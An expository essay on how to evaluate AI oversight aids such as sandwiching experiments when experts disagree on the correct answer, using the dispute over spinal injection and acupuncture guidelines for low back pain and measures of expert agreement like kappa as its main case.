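# Evaluating oversight aids where experts disagree about the correct answer

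## What an oversight aid is and why its evaluation normally needs an answer key

An oversight aid is any tool or procedure that helps a person judge work or advice they could not judge well alone. It may be an AI system that criticises another system's medical advice, a second reader of the same scan, or a prompt on a doctor's screen that lists what to check before ordering a test. The person who makes the judgement is called the overseer, although a weaker AI model can also fill that role.

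To find out whether an aid helps, an evaluator normally gives overseers a set of cases, records their decisions with and without the aid, and scores both sets against an answer key: the answers that the evaluator treats as correct. Medicine calls the key the reference standard. The difference between the two scores is the uplift:

uplift = score with the aid − score without the aid

Suppose an overseer reads 100 statements of back-pain advice and marks each one sound or unsound. If 60 of the marks match the answer key without the aid and 70 match with it, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

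The unaided score needs to be measured as carefully as the aided one. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports one experiment in which human raters verified factual accuracy without help and nine in which they had different forms of AI assistance. The researchers had already measured unaided raters once, but did so again because rater performance may vary with the time of day or the week. Such precautions make the comparison between the two scores more reliable, but they don't correct errors in the answer key, which is used to calculate both.

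### Sandwiching

Researchers who test oversight aids on AI systems often use a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experiment. "Scalable oversight" is the field's name for the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors. In a sandwiching experiment the model's ability on some task lies between that of two groups of people, and the work goes as follows:

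1. Researchers pick a task on which the model can do better than an ordinary participant but worse than a specialist.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, using whatever aid is under test. They may not consult the experts or anything that experts have written.
3. They keep adjusting their approach until they are convinced that the model performs well.
4. Only then do the experts come in. They score the result and compare it with what the same model does under their own careful supervision.
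5. The researchers revise the aid and start again.

As an example, Cotra asked whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only appropriate health advice without consulting a clinician or a medical text. If they could, and clinicians confirmed it afterwards, the same technique might be worth trusting later on models that no clinician can check.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in two ways. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and the stored answers of two multiple-choice datasets replaced the experts. One dataset, MMLU, contains exam questions up to professional level. The other, QuALITY, asks about stories of some 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each dataset with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, a weak model by present standards. The researchers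 dropped one person from each group because they scored 84% and 89% without any help, too high to represent non-experts.

The remaining participants gained 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. They also outscored the model working alone, which reached about 66% and 67% with the best prompting the researchers tried.

Later work makes that result look less like oversight. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions that they expected to be hard for anyone without special knowledge. The questions covered law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Talking with a model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. A participant who copied every answer from the model would therefore have gained 20 points without doing any oversight. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 data. On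 MMLU, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, which fits a strategy of answering when you know and accepting the model's answer when you don't.

| Study and task | Without the model (%) | Model alone (%) | With the model (%) | Uplift (points) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | 57.2 | 57.2 | 75.4 | 18.2 | 90.0 |
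| Bowman and colleagues, timed QuALITY | 48.6 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 93.5 |
| Recchia and colleagues, law, medicine, Lojban | 55 | 75 | 71 | 16 | none |

The expert figures are published estimates, and the one for MMLU is only a guess at what a committee of specialists would score.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) still uses this design. It tested a system that asks a non-expert many small multiple-choice questions before an AI plans a website. To score the system, the researchers needed to know what the user wanted, so they decided in advance that a requirements document reconstructed from a real website would count as the user's intent. The score was the share of these requirements that the AI's plan met. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where a language model played the user, the score was 0.36 after ordinary conversation and 0.55 with the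 system. The researchers had an answer key because they wrote it themselves, but nobody can write one in the same way for the question of whether a patient should have a spinal injection.

### The assumption that experts agree

Sandwiching treats the experts' evaluation as the upper limit on how good supervision can be. That limit is a single number only if the experts give the same scores. Suppose that two experts, A and B, agree about 80 of the same 100 statements and give opposite answers on the other 20. Without the aid, the overseer gets 50 of the 80 right and sides with each expert on 10 of the contested 20, which gives a score of 60 with either expert's key. With the aid, the overseer gets 54 of the 80 right and sides with A on 16 of the contested statements and with B on 4. The score is then 54 + 16 = 70 with A's key, an uplift of 10, and 54 + 4 = 58 with B's key, an uplift of −2.

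More generally, if the aid adds *g* correct answers on the agreed statements and moves *s* contested decisions from B's answer to A's, the uplift is *g* + *s* by A's key and *g* − *s* by B's. When *s* exceeds *g*, the aid raises the score under A's key and lowers it under B's. Collecting more statements of the same sort doesn't fix this, because *g* and *s* grow together.

Uncertainty about the right answers also lowers the experts' own scores. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when this uncertainty is high, an expert may do no better than someone who labels at random. For example, if a majority vote sets the key and 90 of 100 experts would call a statement sound, an expert picked at random matches the key 90% of the time. If only 52 would, the expert matches it 52% of the time, which is only slightly better than a coin flip.

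Bowman and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using unambiguous multiple-choice questions, which they listed as a limitation of their results. In the online discussion of Cotra's proposal, one commenter expected sandwiching to work for medical advice but doubted that it would work for moral advice, reasoning that people largely share standards for judging medical advice, while moral experts contradict each other and themselves. Cotra replied that the important factor was how hard it is for evaluators to tell what is going on, rather than whether the question is a moral one.

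HealthBench, a large collection of health conversations for testing AI answers, allows a partial check of the commenter's claim. Physicians judged whether an AI answer met a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that they disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Most cases had only two physicians, so a larger panel would have split more often. But physicians disagreed about as often when the only uncertainty was a genuine medical one (13.4% of cases) as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was badly worded.

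One possible reading is that physicians can agree that an answer handles an open question well, for instance by admitting that the evidence is mixed, even when they would answer the question differently themselves. If so, the commenter is partly right, and an evaluator should fix vague test questions before attributing the disagreement to medicine. Fixing them may not reduce the disagreement much, though, because the uncertainty labels accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Low back pain is a harder test of the claim because the overseer often has to judge the recommendation itself.

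### Low back pain

Back pain affects roughly 540 million people and causes more disability than any other condition, according to *Evidence- and data-driven classification of low back pain via artificial intelligence*. Clinicians describe it partly by where the patient feels it. Axial pain stays in the back, between the lowest ribs and the folds under the buttocks. Radicular pain comes from an irritated nerve root and runs into a limb, along the strip of the body that the root serves. Clinicians call it radiculopathy if it comes with tingling, weakness or lost reflexes. *Contemporary clinical perspectives on chronic low back pain* adds referred pain, which spreads into the groin, buttock or upper thigh and rarely passes the knee.

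Back pain is also classified by cause. It is specific when a clinician can trace it to a definite problem such as a fracture, a cancer, an infection or a damaged nerve root. The rest, about 90% of cases, is called non-specific. That figure goes back to a 1966 study in general practice, which could not identify a source of pain in 79% of men and 89% of women. *Chronic Low Back Pain* observes that writers have repeated the conclusion ever since, although imaging and specialist care have improved.

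The cause of low back pain is hard to find. Several structures in the lower back can hurt, including the discs, the small facet joints that link the vertebrae, and the sacroiliac joints between spine and pelvis. Worn discs and joints also turn up in people who have no pain, so a scan that shows a worn disc does not prove that the disc is causing the pain. Physical examination changes the odds only modestly. A positive result on a group of sacroiliac tests has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2, meaning it multiplies the odds of sacroiliac pain by 3.2. For a patient who had a 20% chance of sacroiliac pain before the tests, a positive result raises it to about 44%.

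Doctors can go further and inject fluid into a disc to see whether this reproduces the pain (discography), or numb a joint to see whether the pain stops (a block). The results vary widely. *Diagnostic evidence in suspected discogenic low back pain* describes two cohorts. In one, of 92 patients, 39% had a positive discography and 9% had facet joint pain. In the other, of 120 patients, 26% had disc pain and 40% had facet joint pain. The patients may have differed or the tests may have erred, and there is no better test to settle which. *Clinical classification in low back pain* concludes that the field has no gold standard for the true source of pain, only imperfect reference standards whose validity is disputed. The authors still consider these adequate for most patients.

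### Why a key can be missing

Back-pain advice can lack an answer key because the facts are unsettled, the categories are unclear, or people weigh benefits and harms differently. More research would help with some of these problems more than others.

An evaluator has the best chance of getting an answer key when experts disagree about unsettled facts. Larger and better trials can show whether a treatment relieves pain better than a sham procedure, so an evaluator who waits may eventually get a key. The source of a patient's pain is also a matter of fact, but finding it takes a better reference standard, because testing more patients with the same disputed injections would not reveal it.

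Two experts can agree on every fact about a patient and still classify the case differently because the categories are unclear. Most authors count fractures and nerve damage as specific causes of pain, but they disagree about whether degenerative conditions such as disc disease are specific or non-specific. Definitions of "chronic" have also differed. A French health agency defined it as pain lasting more than three months, while an American society of pain physicians required at least six. An evaluator can often prevent such disagreements by writing the definition into the question.

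Research alone cannot settle which definition to use, but it can narrow the disagreement, since those who call degenerative pain non-specific do so partly because current tests cannot reliably tie pain to a structure. According to *Effect of diagnostic labelling on management intentions for non‐specific low back pain*, critics also make the practical objections that the non-specific label signals to patients that their clinician does not know what is wrong and that it hinders individual care, and the North American Spine Society appeared to reject the label in a 2020 guideline.

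People would still weigh benefits and harms differently even if the evidence were perfect. Two clinicians may accept the same trial results, which show a small average benefit and a rare serious complication, and still give opposite advice. Research can estimate the size of the benefit and the rate of the complication more precisely, but it cannot determine how much risk the benefit justifies.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports on experts who rated AI responses after a 90-minute session meant to align their use of the scale. On the handling of boundaries, one expert gave 92% of the responses a 2, while another spread ratings over 3, 4 and 5. The first expert's ratings reflected a firm view of what an AI must disclaim, not a misreading of the instructions. For the two to agree, one would have had to give up a clinical philosophy. A third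 expert said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Questions like these can have an answer key only relative to stated priorities, such as those of a particular patient.

In a live dispute, such as the one over spinal injections, these causes can occur together, and the conflicting answers alone do not reveal which is at work. An evaluator without a trustworthy key has to use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for correctness. The main candidates are:

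- **Agreement with experts.** The evaluator checks whether the aid brings overseers closer to what experts decide. This misleads when the experts share an error.
- **Accuracy estimated without a key.** A latent class model treats the true answer as unobserved and works out how often each rater is right from the pattern of agreement between raters. The estimate depends on what the model assumes about how their errors are related.
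- **Performance on the settled parts of a question.** Some parts do have known answers, and an evaluator can add more by planting errors for the overseer to find, or can borrow methods from experiments on debate between AI systems. Success there may not carry over to the contested part.
- **The quality of the decision process.** Did the overseer look at the relevant evidence, and notice what was missing from it? A careful process can still end in a bad decision.
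- **Downstream outcomes.** These are what happens to patients afterwards: their pain, their function, their return to work. Back-pain researchers dispute which of them should count.

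## Back-pain guidelines that contradict each other

In 2021 the American College of Occupational and Environmental Medicine recommended against interventional procedures for low back disorders, but in 2022 the American Society of Pain and Neuroscience recommended all the common ones. Interventional procedures are treatments that a doctor gives through a needle, usually guided by imaging. The doctor may inject a local anaesthetic, a steroid or both into the epidural space around the spinal nerves, a facet or sacroiliac joint, or the muscle beside the spine. In radiofrequency ablation the doctor instead heats a nerve so that it stops carrying pain signals.

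Other guidelines are just as divided. A 2023 comparison of 21 of them found no consistent advice for or against any interventional procedure, even after accounting for the quality of each guideline. Busse, Genevay and colleagues (2025) cited that comparison as a reason for writing a new guideline, *Commonly used interventional procedures for non-cancer chronic spine pain*, which the BMJ published in February 2025. Within a month, 34 medical societies had asked the journal to retract it.

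### The BMJ guideline

The panel had 22 members: ten clinicians, eight specialists in research methods and four people living with chronic spine pain. Six of the clinicians had performed the procedures. Three of the patients had received them, and two of those reported relief. No member had a financial conflict of interest or declared a strong opinion for or against the procedures. A strong recommendation needed support from 80% of the panel, and a conditional one needed a majority.

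The panel took its evidence on benefits from a review of randomised trials by Wang, Martin and colleagues, *Common interventional procedures for chronic non-cancer spine pain* (2025). They found 132 eligible trials and pooled 81, with 7,977 patients in all. The trials were small, with a median of 64 patients. Of the 51 trials they did not pool, 38 had found no difference between two similar procedures, such as two routes into the epidural space. The panel's clinicians advised treating each of these pairs as one procedure.

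The pooling method was a network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons with indirect ones. Suppose some trials find that procedure X lowers pain by 0.5 cm more than a sham (an imitation of the procedure), and others find that Y lowers it by 0.3 cm more than X. A statistician can estimate that Y beats the sham by 0.8 cm, even if no trial compared the two. This estimate is valid only if the two sets of trials are similar in everything that affects how well the procedures work. The societies later attacked this assumption.

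Patients marked their pain on a 10 cm line. The table gives the review's main results. A negative number means less pain than after the sham treatment.

| Pain | Procedure | Difference from sham, cm (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axial | Epidural, anaesthetic | 0.28 (−1.18 to 1.75) | Moderate |
| Axial | Epidural, anaesthetic and steroid | 0.20 (−1.11 to 1.51) | Moderate |
| Axial | Epidural, steroid | 0.39 (−0.94 to 1.71) | Low |
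| Axial | Joint, steroid | 0.83 (−0.26 to 1.93) | Moderate |
| Axial | Joint, anaesthetic | 0.63 (−0.57 to 1.83) | Low |
| Axial | Joint, anaesthetic and steroid | 0.22 (−0.42 to 0.87) | Low |
| Axial | Muscle, anaesthetic | −0.53 (−1.97 to 0.92) | Low |
| Axial | Muscle, anaesthetic and steroid | 1.82 (−0.29 to 3.93) | Low |
| Radicular | Epidural, anaesthetic and steroid | −0.49 (−1.54 to 0.55) | Moderate |
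| Radicular | Epidural, anaesthetic | −0.26 (−1.37 to 0.84) | Low |
| Radicular | Epidural, steroid | −0.56 (−1.30 to 0.17) | Low |
| Radicular | Radiofrequency on the nerve-root ganglion | 0.15 (−0.98 to 1.28) | Moderate |

All twelve intervals include zero. Wang and colleagues took 1.5 cm as the smallest change patients find worthwhile, and ten of the intervals rule out an average benefit that large. The exceptions are the muscle injection of anaesthetic and, narrowly, the combined epidural for radicular pain.

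The certainty ratings follow GRADE, which starts evidence from randomised trials at "high" and lowers the grade for problems such as bias or imprecision. No evidence in the review kept the top grade. The evidence on radiofrequency ablation of the joint nerves was of very low certainty, partly because the measured benefit depended on whether the doctor giving the treatment knew if it was real. In four trials where the doctor knew, ablation reduced pain by 1.74 cm more than the sham. In seven trials where the doctor did not know, the difference was 0.23 cm, with an interval that included zero.

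For pain that lasts three months or more and does not come from cancer or inflammatory arthritis, the panel strongly recommended against joint ablation and every procedure in the table. It said doctors should offer them only in clinical trials.

GRADE normally reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, but one exception covers treatments whose benefit is doubtful and whose harm or burden is well established. The evidence on medical harm was weak. The panel estimated, with low certainty, that 0.7% of patients get a deep infection after some of the procedures and 8.6% have pain or stiffness for more than two days. It also knew of very rare cases of paralysis and death, but could not calculate a rate. The panel was highly certain that the procedures are a burden, because patients travel, lose working time, feel discomfort and often come back every few weeks or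 months. The case for a strong recommendation therefore depends heavily on how much patients mind that burden.

Busse and colleagues surveyed the panel before showing it the results. Its members judged that almost everyone with chronic spine pain would decline a procedure of very uncertain benefit if it carried a well-established risk or burden. Only four respondents had the condition. In a later experiment, a large majority of 424 people with chronic low back pain rejected steroid injections when choosing among non-surgical treatments, which gives the panel's judgement some independent support.

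### The societies' reply

The societies, led by the International Pain and Spine Intervention Society, represent doctors who prescribe or perform the procedures. In the *Multisociety Response to The BMJ Publications on Interventional Spine Procedures* (2025), they complained mainly that the review pooled unlike treatments, combining different regions of the spine and mixing old or abandoned techniques with current ones. For example, Schuster, Broachwala and colleagues (2025), writing for the American Academy of Pain Medicine in *Notable concerns in methodology and conclusions of the Wang et al. Meta-analysis*, noted that the review grouped standard ablation, which heats the nerve to 80°C and destroys tissue, with pulsed radiofrequency, which stays at about 42°C and does not destroy tissue. The review also included trials in which doctors placed the electrode at an angle now thought to miss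 much of the nerve.

If the complaint is right, pooling would hide a real benefit. Suppose a good technique lowers pain by 2 cm and a bad one does nothing. A review with equal numbers of patients on each would report an average reduction of 1 cm, which is below the threshold for a worthwhile change.

The authors answered that they had tested for such differences and found no systematic ones between spinal regions, conditions or ways of doing the procedure (Retraction Watch, *Medical societies call for BMJ to retract ‘misleading and irresponsible’ guideline*). The 38 trials that directly compared similar procedures support some of the grouping. But the review had too few trials to test every condition, and failing to find a difference in sparse data is weak evidence that there is none.

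Wang and colleagues also argued that if the average effect is near zero and some kinds of patient benefit, others must get worse, which they thought unlikely. This holds only if the average really is zero. The combined epidural lowered radicular pain by 0.49 cm on average, about what one would see if a third of patients improved by 1.5 cm and the rest did not change. The argument is stronger for steroid injections into the joints, where even the most favourable end of the interval (−0.26 cm) would allow only about one patient in six to improve by 1.5 cm, unless others got worse.

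The societies also said that the review had left out the strongest trial of one type of lumbar epidural and had misread a trial of neck ablation, recording its entry test as "unclear" when the published methods described it. The review's authors denied excluding any eligible trial. The societies conceded that the review's rules kept the neck trial out of the pooled results because it had not reported average pain scores. Schuster and colleagues still objected that a trial can be informative without fitting the format of a meta-analysis.

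Both groups of critics wanted more practitioners involved. Schuster and colleagues suggested four interventional pain experts, to match the four patients. The guideline lists six clinicians with experience of giving the procedures, so the disagreement must be about how much experience makes someone an expert or how much say the six had. They had some say, since they sorted the treatments, without seeing the trial results, into the categories that the review then pooled.

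The two sides are closer on the evidence than their language suggests. The societies wrote that there are too few good trials for a well-powered meta-analysis, and the panel said that high-quality sham-controlled trials showing a benefit would change its recommendations. They differ over what doctors should do in the meantime. The panel would confine the procedures to research, while the societies would let informed patients choose them and warned that refusals will push people towards surgery or opioids.

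### Money and the journal's decision

The argument about money is over doctors' incomes rather than industry funding, which only one of the review's 81 pooled trials reported. Busse and colleagues wrote that high fees "may act as a perverse incentive" to perform the procedures. They cited 106 doctors at Ontario clinics offering nerve blocks, who billed an average of C$724,183 in a year. They also cited an analysis of 17 review articles on epidural steroids. Nine of the ten articles by doctors who perform interventional procedures reached a positive conclusion, compared with two of the seven by others.

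The American Society of Interventional Pain Physicians responded with a similar charge in its *Request for withdrawal of publication of Rapid Recommendations by Busse et al* (2025), suggesting that the guideline's authors might be seeking academic advancement. It also warned that the guideline could endanger the "professional stability of highly trained specialists" if it affected reimbursement, a concern that lends some support to the point about incentives. In the accompanying editorial, *Spinal interventions for chronic back pain* (2025), Ballantyne, a pain specialist who had peer-reviewed the trial review, wanted payments rebalanced towards treatments other than procedures.

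The figures for the 17 reviews don't show who is right about the injections, since they could reflect over-optimism among practitioners, excessive doubt among everyone else, or some of each. Whatever the explanation, an evaluator testing an oversight aid will probably get a different answer key by recruiting experts from pain clinics than by recruiting general internists.

The BMJ published the criticisms and the authors' responses, and a spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal had "no plans to take further action". In May 2025 the American Academy of Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation published *Academy Rejects Recent Interventional Procedures Guideline in the British Medical Journal*. A group of its members had assessed the guideline with AGREE II, a checklist for guideline quality, and concluded that following it would harm patients.

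The dispute was no closer to being settled in 2026. In July, Arnold's *Interventions for Noncancer Chronic Spine Pain* (2026) summarised the panel's findings for American family doctors, with a note that coverage did not imply endorsement. In August, a large Chinese group published another set of recommendations. *Multidisciplinary expert consensus on clinical diagnosis and therapies for low back pain* (Gao, Chai and colleagues, 2026) stated that the field still lacked a unified clinical pathway, and set strict indications for surgery and other invasive treatments.

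### Acupuncture, and the choice between sham and usual care

Guidelines divide differently over acupuncture. Zhou, Salman and McGregor (2024), in *Recent clinical practice guidelines for the management of low back pain*, compared 22 guidelines published between 2017 and 2022. Of the 14 that dealt specifically with chronic pain, 11 recommended acupuncture. The three that did not came from the North American Spine Society, Qatar and a Canadian primary-care group. The 11 included the American College of Occupational and Environmental Medicine, which rejected injections. An evaluator therefore can't assume that guideline writers who are strict about one treatment will be strict about another.

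The count of recommendations depends on how one reads the wording. Zhou, Salman and McGregor classed "consider" and "may be used" as recommendations, as well as firmer terms such as "offer". Interpretation was also a problem for an earlier overview of 15 guidelines, which critics said had misreported the advice on acupuncture in ten of them. Oliveira, Maher and colleagues, who wrote the overview, had to recheck the guidelines, as they explained in their *Reply to the Letter to the Editor of S. Birch et al* (2018).

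Two guideline panels can also read the same trial correctly and give opposite advice. Imagine a trial with three groups, in which pain falls by 1.0 point out of 10 with usual care, by 2.5 points with sham acupuncture and by 2.9 points with real acupuncture. Real acupuncture reduces pain by 1.9 points more than usual care, but by only 0.4 points more than the sham. If both panels require a difference of at least 1.5 points, the one that compares acupuncture with usual care will recommend it, and the one that compares it with the sham will reject it.

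The two results are linked by simple addition:

real − usual care = (real − sham) + (sham − usual care)

The first bracket, 0.4, is the effect of inserting the needles in the prescribed way. The second, 1.5, is what patients gain from everything else about the treatment, such as attention and the expectation of relief. It may overstate that gain, because people who know they have received a treatment may report less pain than they feel. If the sham itself has a physical effect, the first bracket will understate the effect of the needling.

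Wang and colleagues chose the sham as their reference because it was the most common control and because invasive procedures have large placebo effects. That is the right choice for testing whether the drug or the heat has an effect of its own. Shaughnessy (2025), in *Practice Guideline*, a summary for family doctors, objected that failing to beat a placebo is not the same as failing to work. He wrote that "better is better", whatever the cause of a reduction in pain. He also noted that the review did not report how many patients improved in the comparison groups, so readers could not tell how large the placebo response was.

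His objection is fair for a patient whose only alternative is usual care. It is weaker if a safer or cheaper treatment would give the patient the same attention and expectation of improvement, because the patient could get most of the benefit without a needle near the spine. Some clinicians would also think it wrong to offer a procedure whose benefit does not come from its intended mechanism.

Reviews that use usual care as the comparison continue to favour acupuncture. *Cost-effectiveness of recommended interventions for managing low back pain* (2026) covered 20 economic studies, all from high-income countries, and listed acupuncture among the treatments that may be more effective and less costly than usual care. This comparison can help a health service decide what to fund, but it can't show whether the needling itself contributes to the benefit. The count of 11 guidelines out of 14 also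 doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison, since panels may also have used different trials.

### Which disagreements more research could settle

The previous section explained that an answer key can be missing because facts are unsettled, categories are unclear or values differ. The back-pain disputes involve all three, often within a single objection.

| Disagreement | Source | What would help |
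|---|---|---|
| Do injections beat a sham in carefully selected patients? | Evidence | Sham-controlled trials in those patients |
| Did the review omit or misread trials? | Evidence | Checking its records against the trial reports |
| Do pulsed and standard radiofrequency count as one treatment? | Categories, partly evidence | Separate analyses, and trials that compare the two |
| Does "may be used" count as recommending acupuncture? | Categories | A written coding rule |
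| Should sham or usual care decide the advice? | Values, once the question is clear | Reporting both comparisons |
| Is an uncertain benefit worth the burden and a rare disaster? | Values | Surveys of patients, which show how far they differ |
| What should doctors offer until better trials exist? | Values | Agreement on who has to prove what |

The disagreement over how to group treatments is the hardest to classify. Whether 42°C and 80°C have the same effect on pain is a factual question, but every pair of treatments differs in some way, and no experiment can determine how large a difference a reviewer may ignore. The omitted-trial complaint should be easy to resolve, and doing so might change the pooled numbers without changing anyone's advice.

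### Scoring one aid under several keys

An evaluator who wants to test an aid before these disputes end could score the same decisions under each defensible answer key.

In an invented case of 100 patients with chronic back pain, clinicians inject 60 without the aid and 30 with it. Under key A, modelled on the BMJ panel's advice, nobody should have an injection. Under key B, closer to the societies' position, only 50 selected patients should have one. Clinicians inject 45 of those 50 without the aid and 27 with it.

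| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Selected patients, injected | 45 | 27 |
| Selected patients, not injected | 5 | 23 |
| Other patients, injected | 15 | 3 |
| Other patients, not injected | 35 | 47 |
| **Correct under key A** | 5 + 35 = **40** | 23 + 47 = **70** |
| **Correct under key B** | 45 + 35 = **80** | 27 + 47 = **74** |

The aid prevented 12 injections that both keys count as mistakes and 18 that only key A counts as mistakes. These are *g* and *s* from the previous section, so the uplift is 12 + 18 = 30 percentage points under key A and 12 − 18 = −6 under key B.

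The first result alone would have looked like a large success, and the second alone would have looked like a failure. Given both results, a hospital that accepts the BMJ guideline has reason to adopt the aid, and one that follows the societies has reason to be wary. Both hospitals can also see that the aid did well on the patients for whom the answer keys agree, where correct decisions rose from 35 to 47 out of 50.

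It is tempting to average the two results and report an uplift of 12 points. But averaging assumes that each key is equally likely to be right. If *p* is the probability that key A is right, and key B is the only alternative, the expected uplift is

30*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 36*p* − 6

which is positive whenever *p* is above one in six. That is a useful result for readers who have a view about *p*. An evaluator has no neutral way to choose it for them, because the BMJ panel and the societies would give very different figures.

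Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. Under key B, the aid prevents 12 needless injections and causes 18 patients to miss one they should have had. If a missed injection is half as bad as a needless one, the aid's net benefit is equivalent to preventing 12 − 9 = 3 needless injections. If a missed injection is more than two-thirds as bad, the aid does more harm than good. So people who accept the same key can still disagree about whether the aid helped.

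A good score under one key may also have a trivial cause. If a screen showed "do not inject" for every patient and clinicians obeyed, they would score 100% under key A, even though the screen hadn't helped them judge any case. Under key B they would score 50%, well below their unaided 80%. A developer who builds an aid from the BMJ guideline and then tests it against the same guideline has a milder form of this problem.

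Chatbots raise the same issue when an evaluator scores them by concordance, the share of their answers that match a guideline. By Wang and colleagues' summary, a chatbot that advised against every common injection for low back pain would agree fully with the American College of Occupational and Environmental Medicine's 2021 position and not at all with the American Society of Pain and Neuroscience's 2022 one. If it recommended acupuncture for chronic pain, it would match 11 of the 14 guidelines in the 2024 comparison. A concordance score means little unless the evaluator names the guideline and its edition, and explains how they marked answers such as "this may be considered". Even then, the score measures the chatbot's advice, but the uplift depends on what people decide after reading it.

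To score an aid under several answer keys, the evaluator must decide which keys are defensible. With enough keys, almost any aid will look good under one and bad under another. The evaluator can limit this by fixing the list before seeing results and by including every current guideline that meets a stated standard. If the uplift is positive under all of them, the finding does not depend on which guideline is right, although all of them could be wrong. If the uplift is positive under some and negative under others, the evaluator can report how the aid changes decisions but not whether it improves them.

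Key B is also harder to apply than Key A, which needs no judgement about individuals once they meet the guideline's criteria. The societies defend injections for "appropriately selected patients" without naming a test that would pick out 50 in 100. A diagnostic block, the numbing test described earlier, is one candidate, but the review found no important difference in results between the 30 of 81 pooled trials that required a positive block and the rest. Without an agreed test, the evaluator would have to ask practitioners to choose the 50 patients, and they might not agree on which ones.

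## Agreement with experts as a measure of correctness

When no test can identify which patients should have an injection, an evaluator can still ask several practitioners to choose, then count how often they choose the same patients. Someone evaluating an oversight aid can likewise treat a rise in agreement between overseers and experts as a sign that the aid helped. How strong a sign it is depends on how often two people would agree by chance, how accurate the expert is, and whether the overseer and the expert tend to make the same mistakes.

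### Kappa

Two raters who each call 90 of 100 scans abnormal, and pick the 90 at random, will still give the same answer on about 82 of them. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this luck:

κ = (*o* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *o* is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *c*, the chance level, is the share on which they would agree if each kept their usual rate of yes and no but ignored the case. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

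Both pairs of raters in this invented example agree on 90 scans out of 100:

| Findings | Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | *o* | *c* | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Lopsided | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

When findings are evenly split, each rater says yes to half the scans. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. In the lopsided case, each rater says yes to 90 scans, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. The lower value reflects weak agreement on the rare normal scans. At least one rater called 15 scans normal, but both raters called only 5 of them normal.

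Kappa also reveals when an overseer agrees with experts only by always giving the most common answer. If two raters each marked 90 of 100 scans abnormal, an overseer who marked all 100 abnormal would match either rater on 90 scans but have a kappa of 0.

When a finding is very rare, kappa can be low even if raters hardly ever disagree. Doktor, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI*, had one radiologist and two chiropractors grade 177 disc levels in 59 people. For slipped vertebrae, each pair of raters reached 99.8% agreement, with partial credit for near misses, but the kappas ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. A coefficient less affected by the rarity of a finding was 0.99. Agreement was high because nearly every level was normal and the raters graded it that way, but the sample had too few slipped vertebrae to show whether they could reliably recognise one.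 An evaluator should therefore report raw agreement and kappa together, along with how common the finding was.

### How far experts agree about spine scans

*Variability in diagnostic error rates of 10 MRI centers* (2017) compared reports on a 63-year-old woman with back pain and right-sided radicular symptoms, who had an MRI scan at each of ten centres within three weeks. The ten reports listed 49 distinct findings. None appeared in all ten reports, only one appeared in nine, and about a third appeared in a single report. Agreement between the reports, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.20.

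The study also measured the centres' error rate against an answer key set by two of its authors, spine radiologists from different institutions. The authors had designed the study to test their own belief that centres differ in quality. To set the key, the two radiologists read reference scans made just before and just after the ten, first separately and then together, and agreed on a final diagnosis. The average centre missed 10.9 of the 25 findings in the key (43.6%) and reported 1.6 that were not in it.

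The low kappa probably understates the centres' agreement a little. It covers only findings that at least one centre reported, so it doesn't count agreement on abnormalities that all of them left out. Each centre also took its own images, so some of the disagreement may come from the scanners. Nearly nine in ten errors were omissions, and a radiologist who leaves out minor wear because it would not change the treatment is counted as making the same error as one who overlooks it. The result is still worrying for patients, but it comes from one woman's spine, and we can't tell from it whether the omissions reflect carelessness or a different view of what belongs in a report.

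In a larger Norwegian study, *Reliability of surgeon-reported MRI findings to a national spine register*, Alhaug, Furunes and colleagues (2025) had two spine surgeons reread the scans of 276 patients who had undergone back surgery. The two surgeons did not see the readings that the operating surgeons had already entered in the national register. The study did not try to determine whose readings were right.

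| Finding | Kappa between the study surgeons | Register and surgeon 1 | Register and surgeon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing of the central spinal canal | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Disc herniation (central) | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Narrowing where the nerve leaves the spine | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Bone changes beside a disc, Modic type 1 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Bone changes beside a disc, Modic type 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
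| Disc degeneration and nothing else | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Narrowing at the side of the canal | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Herniation beyond the nerve opening | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Researchers use different labels for the same level of agreement, so it is safer to compare the numbers. For example, Alhaug and colleagues call a kappa of 0.75 "moderate" in their tables but "substantial" in their abstract, which is the label for that value on an older, more lenient scale.

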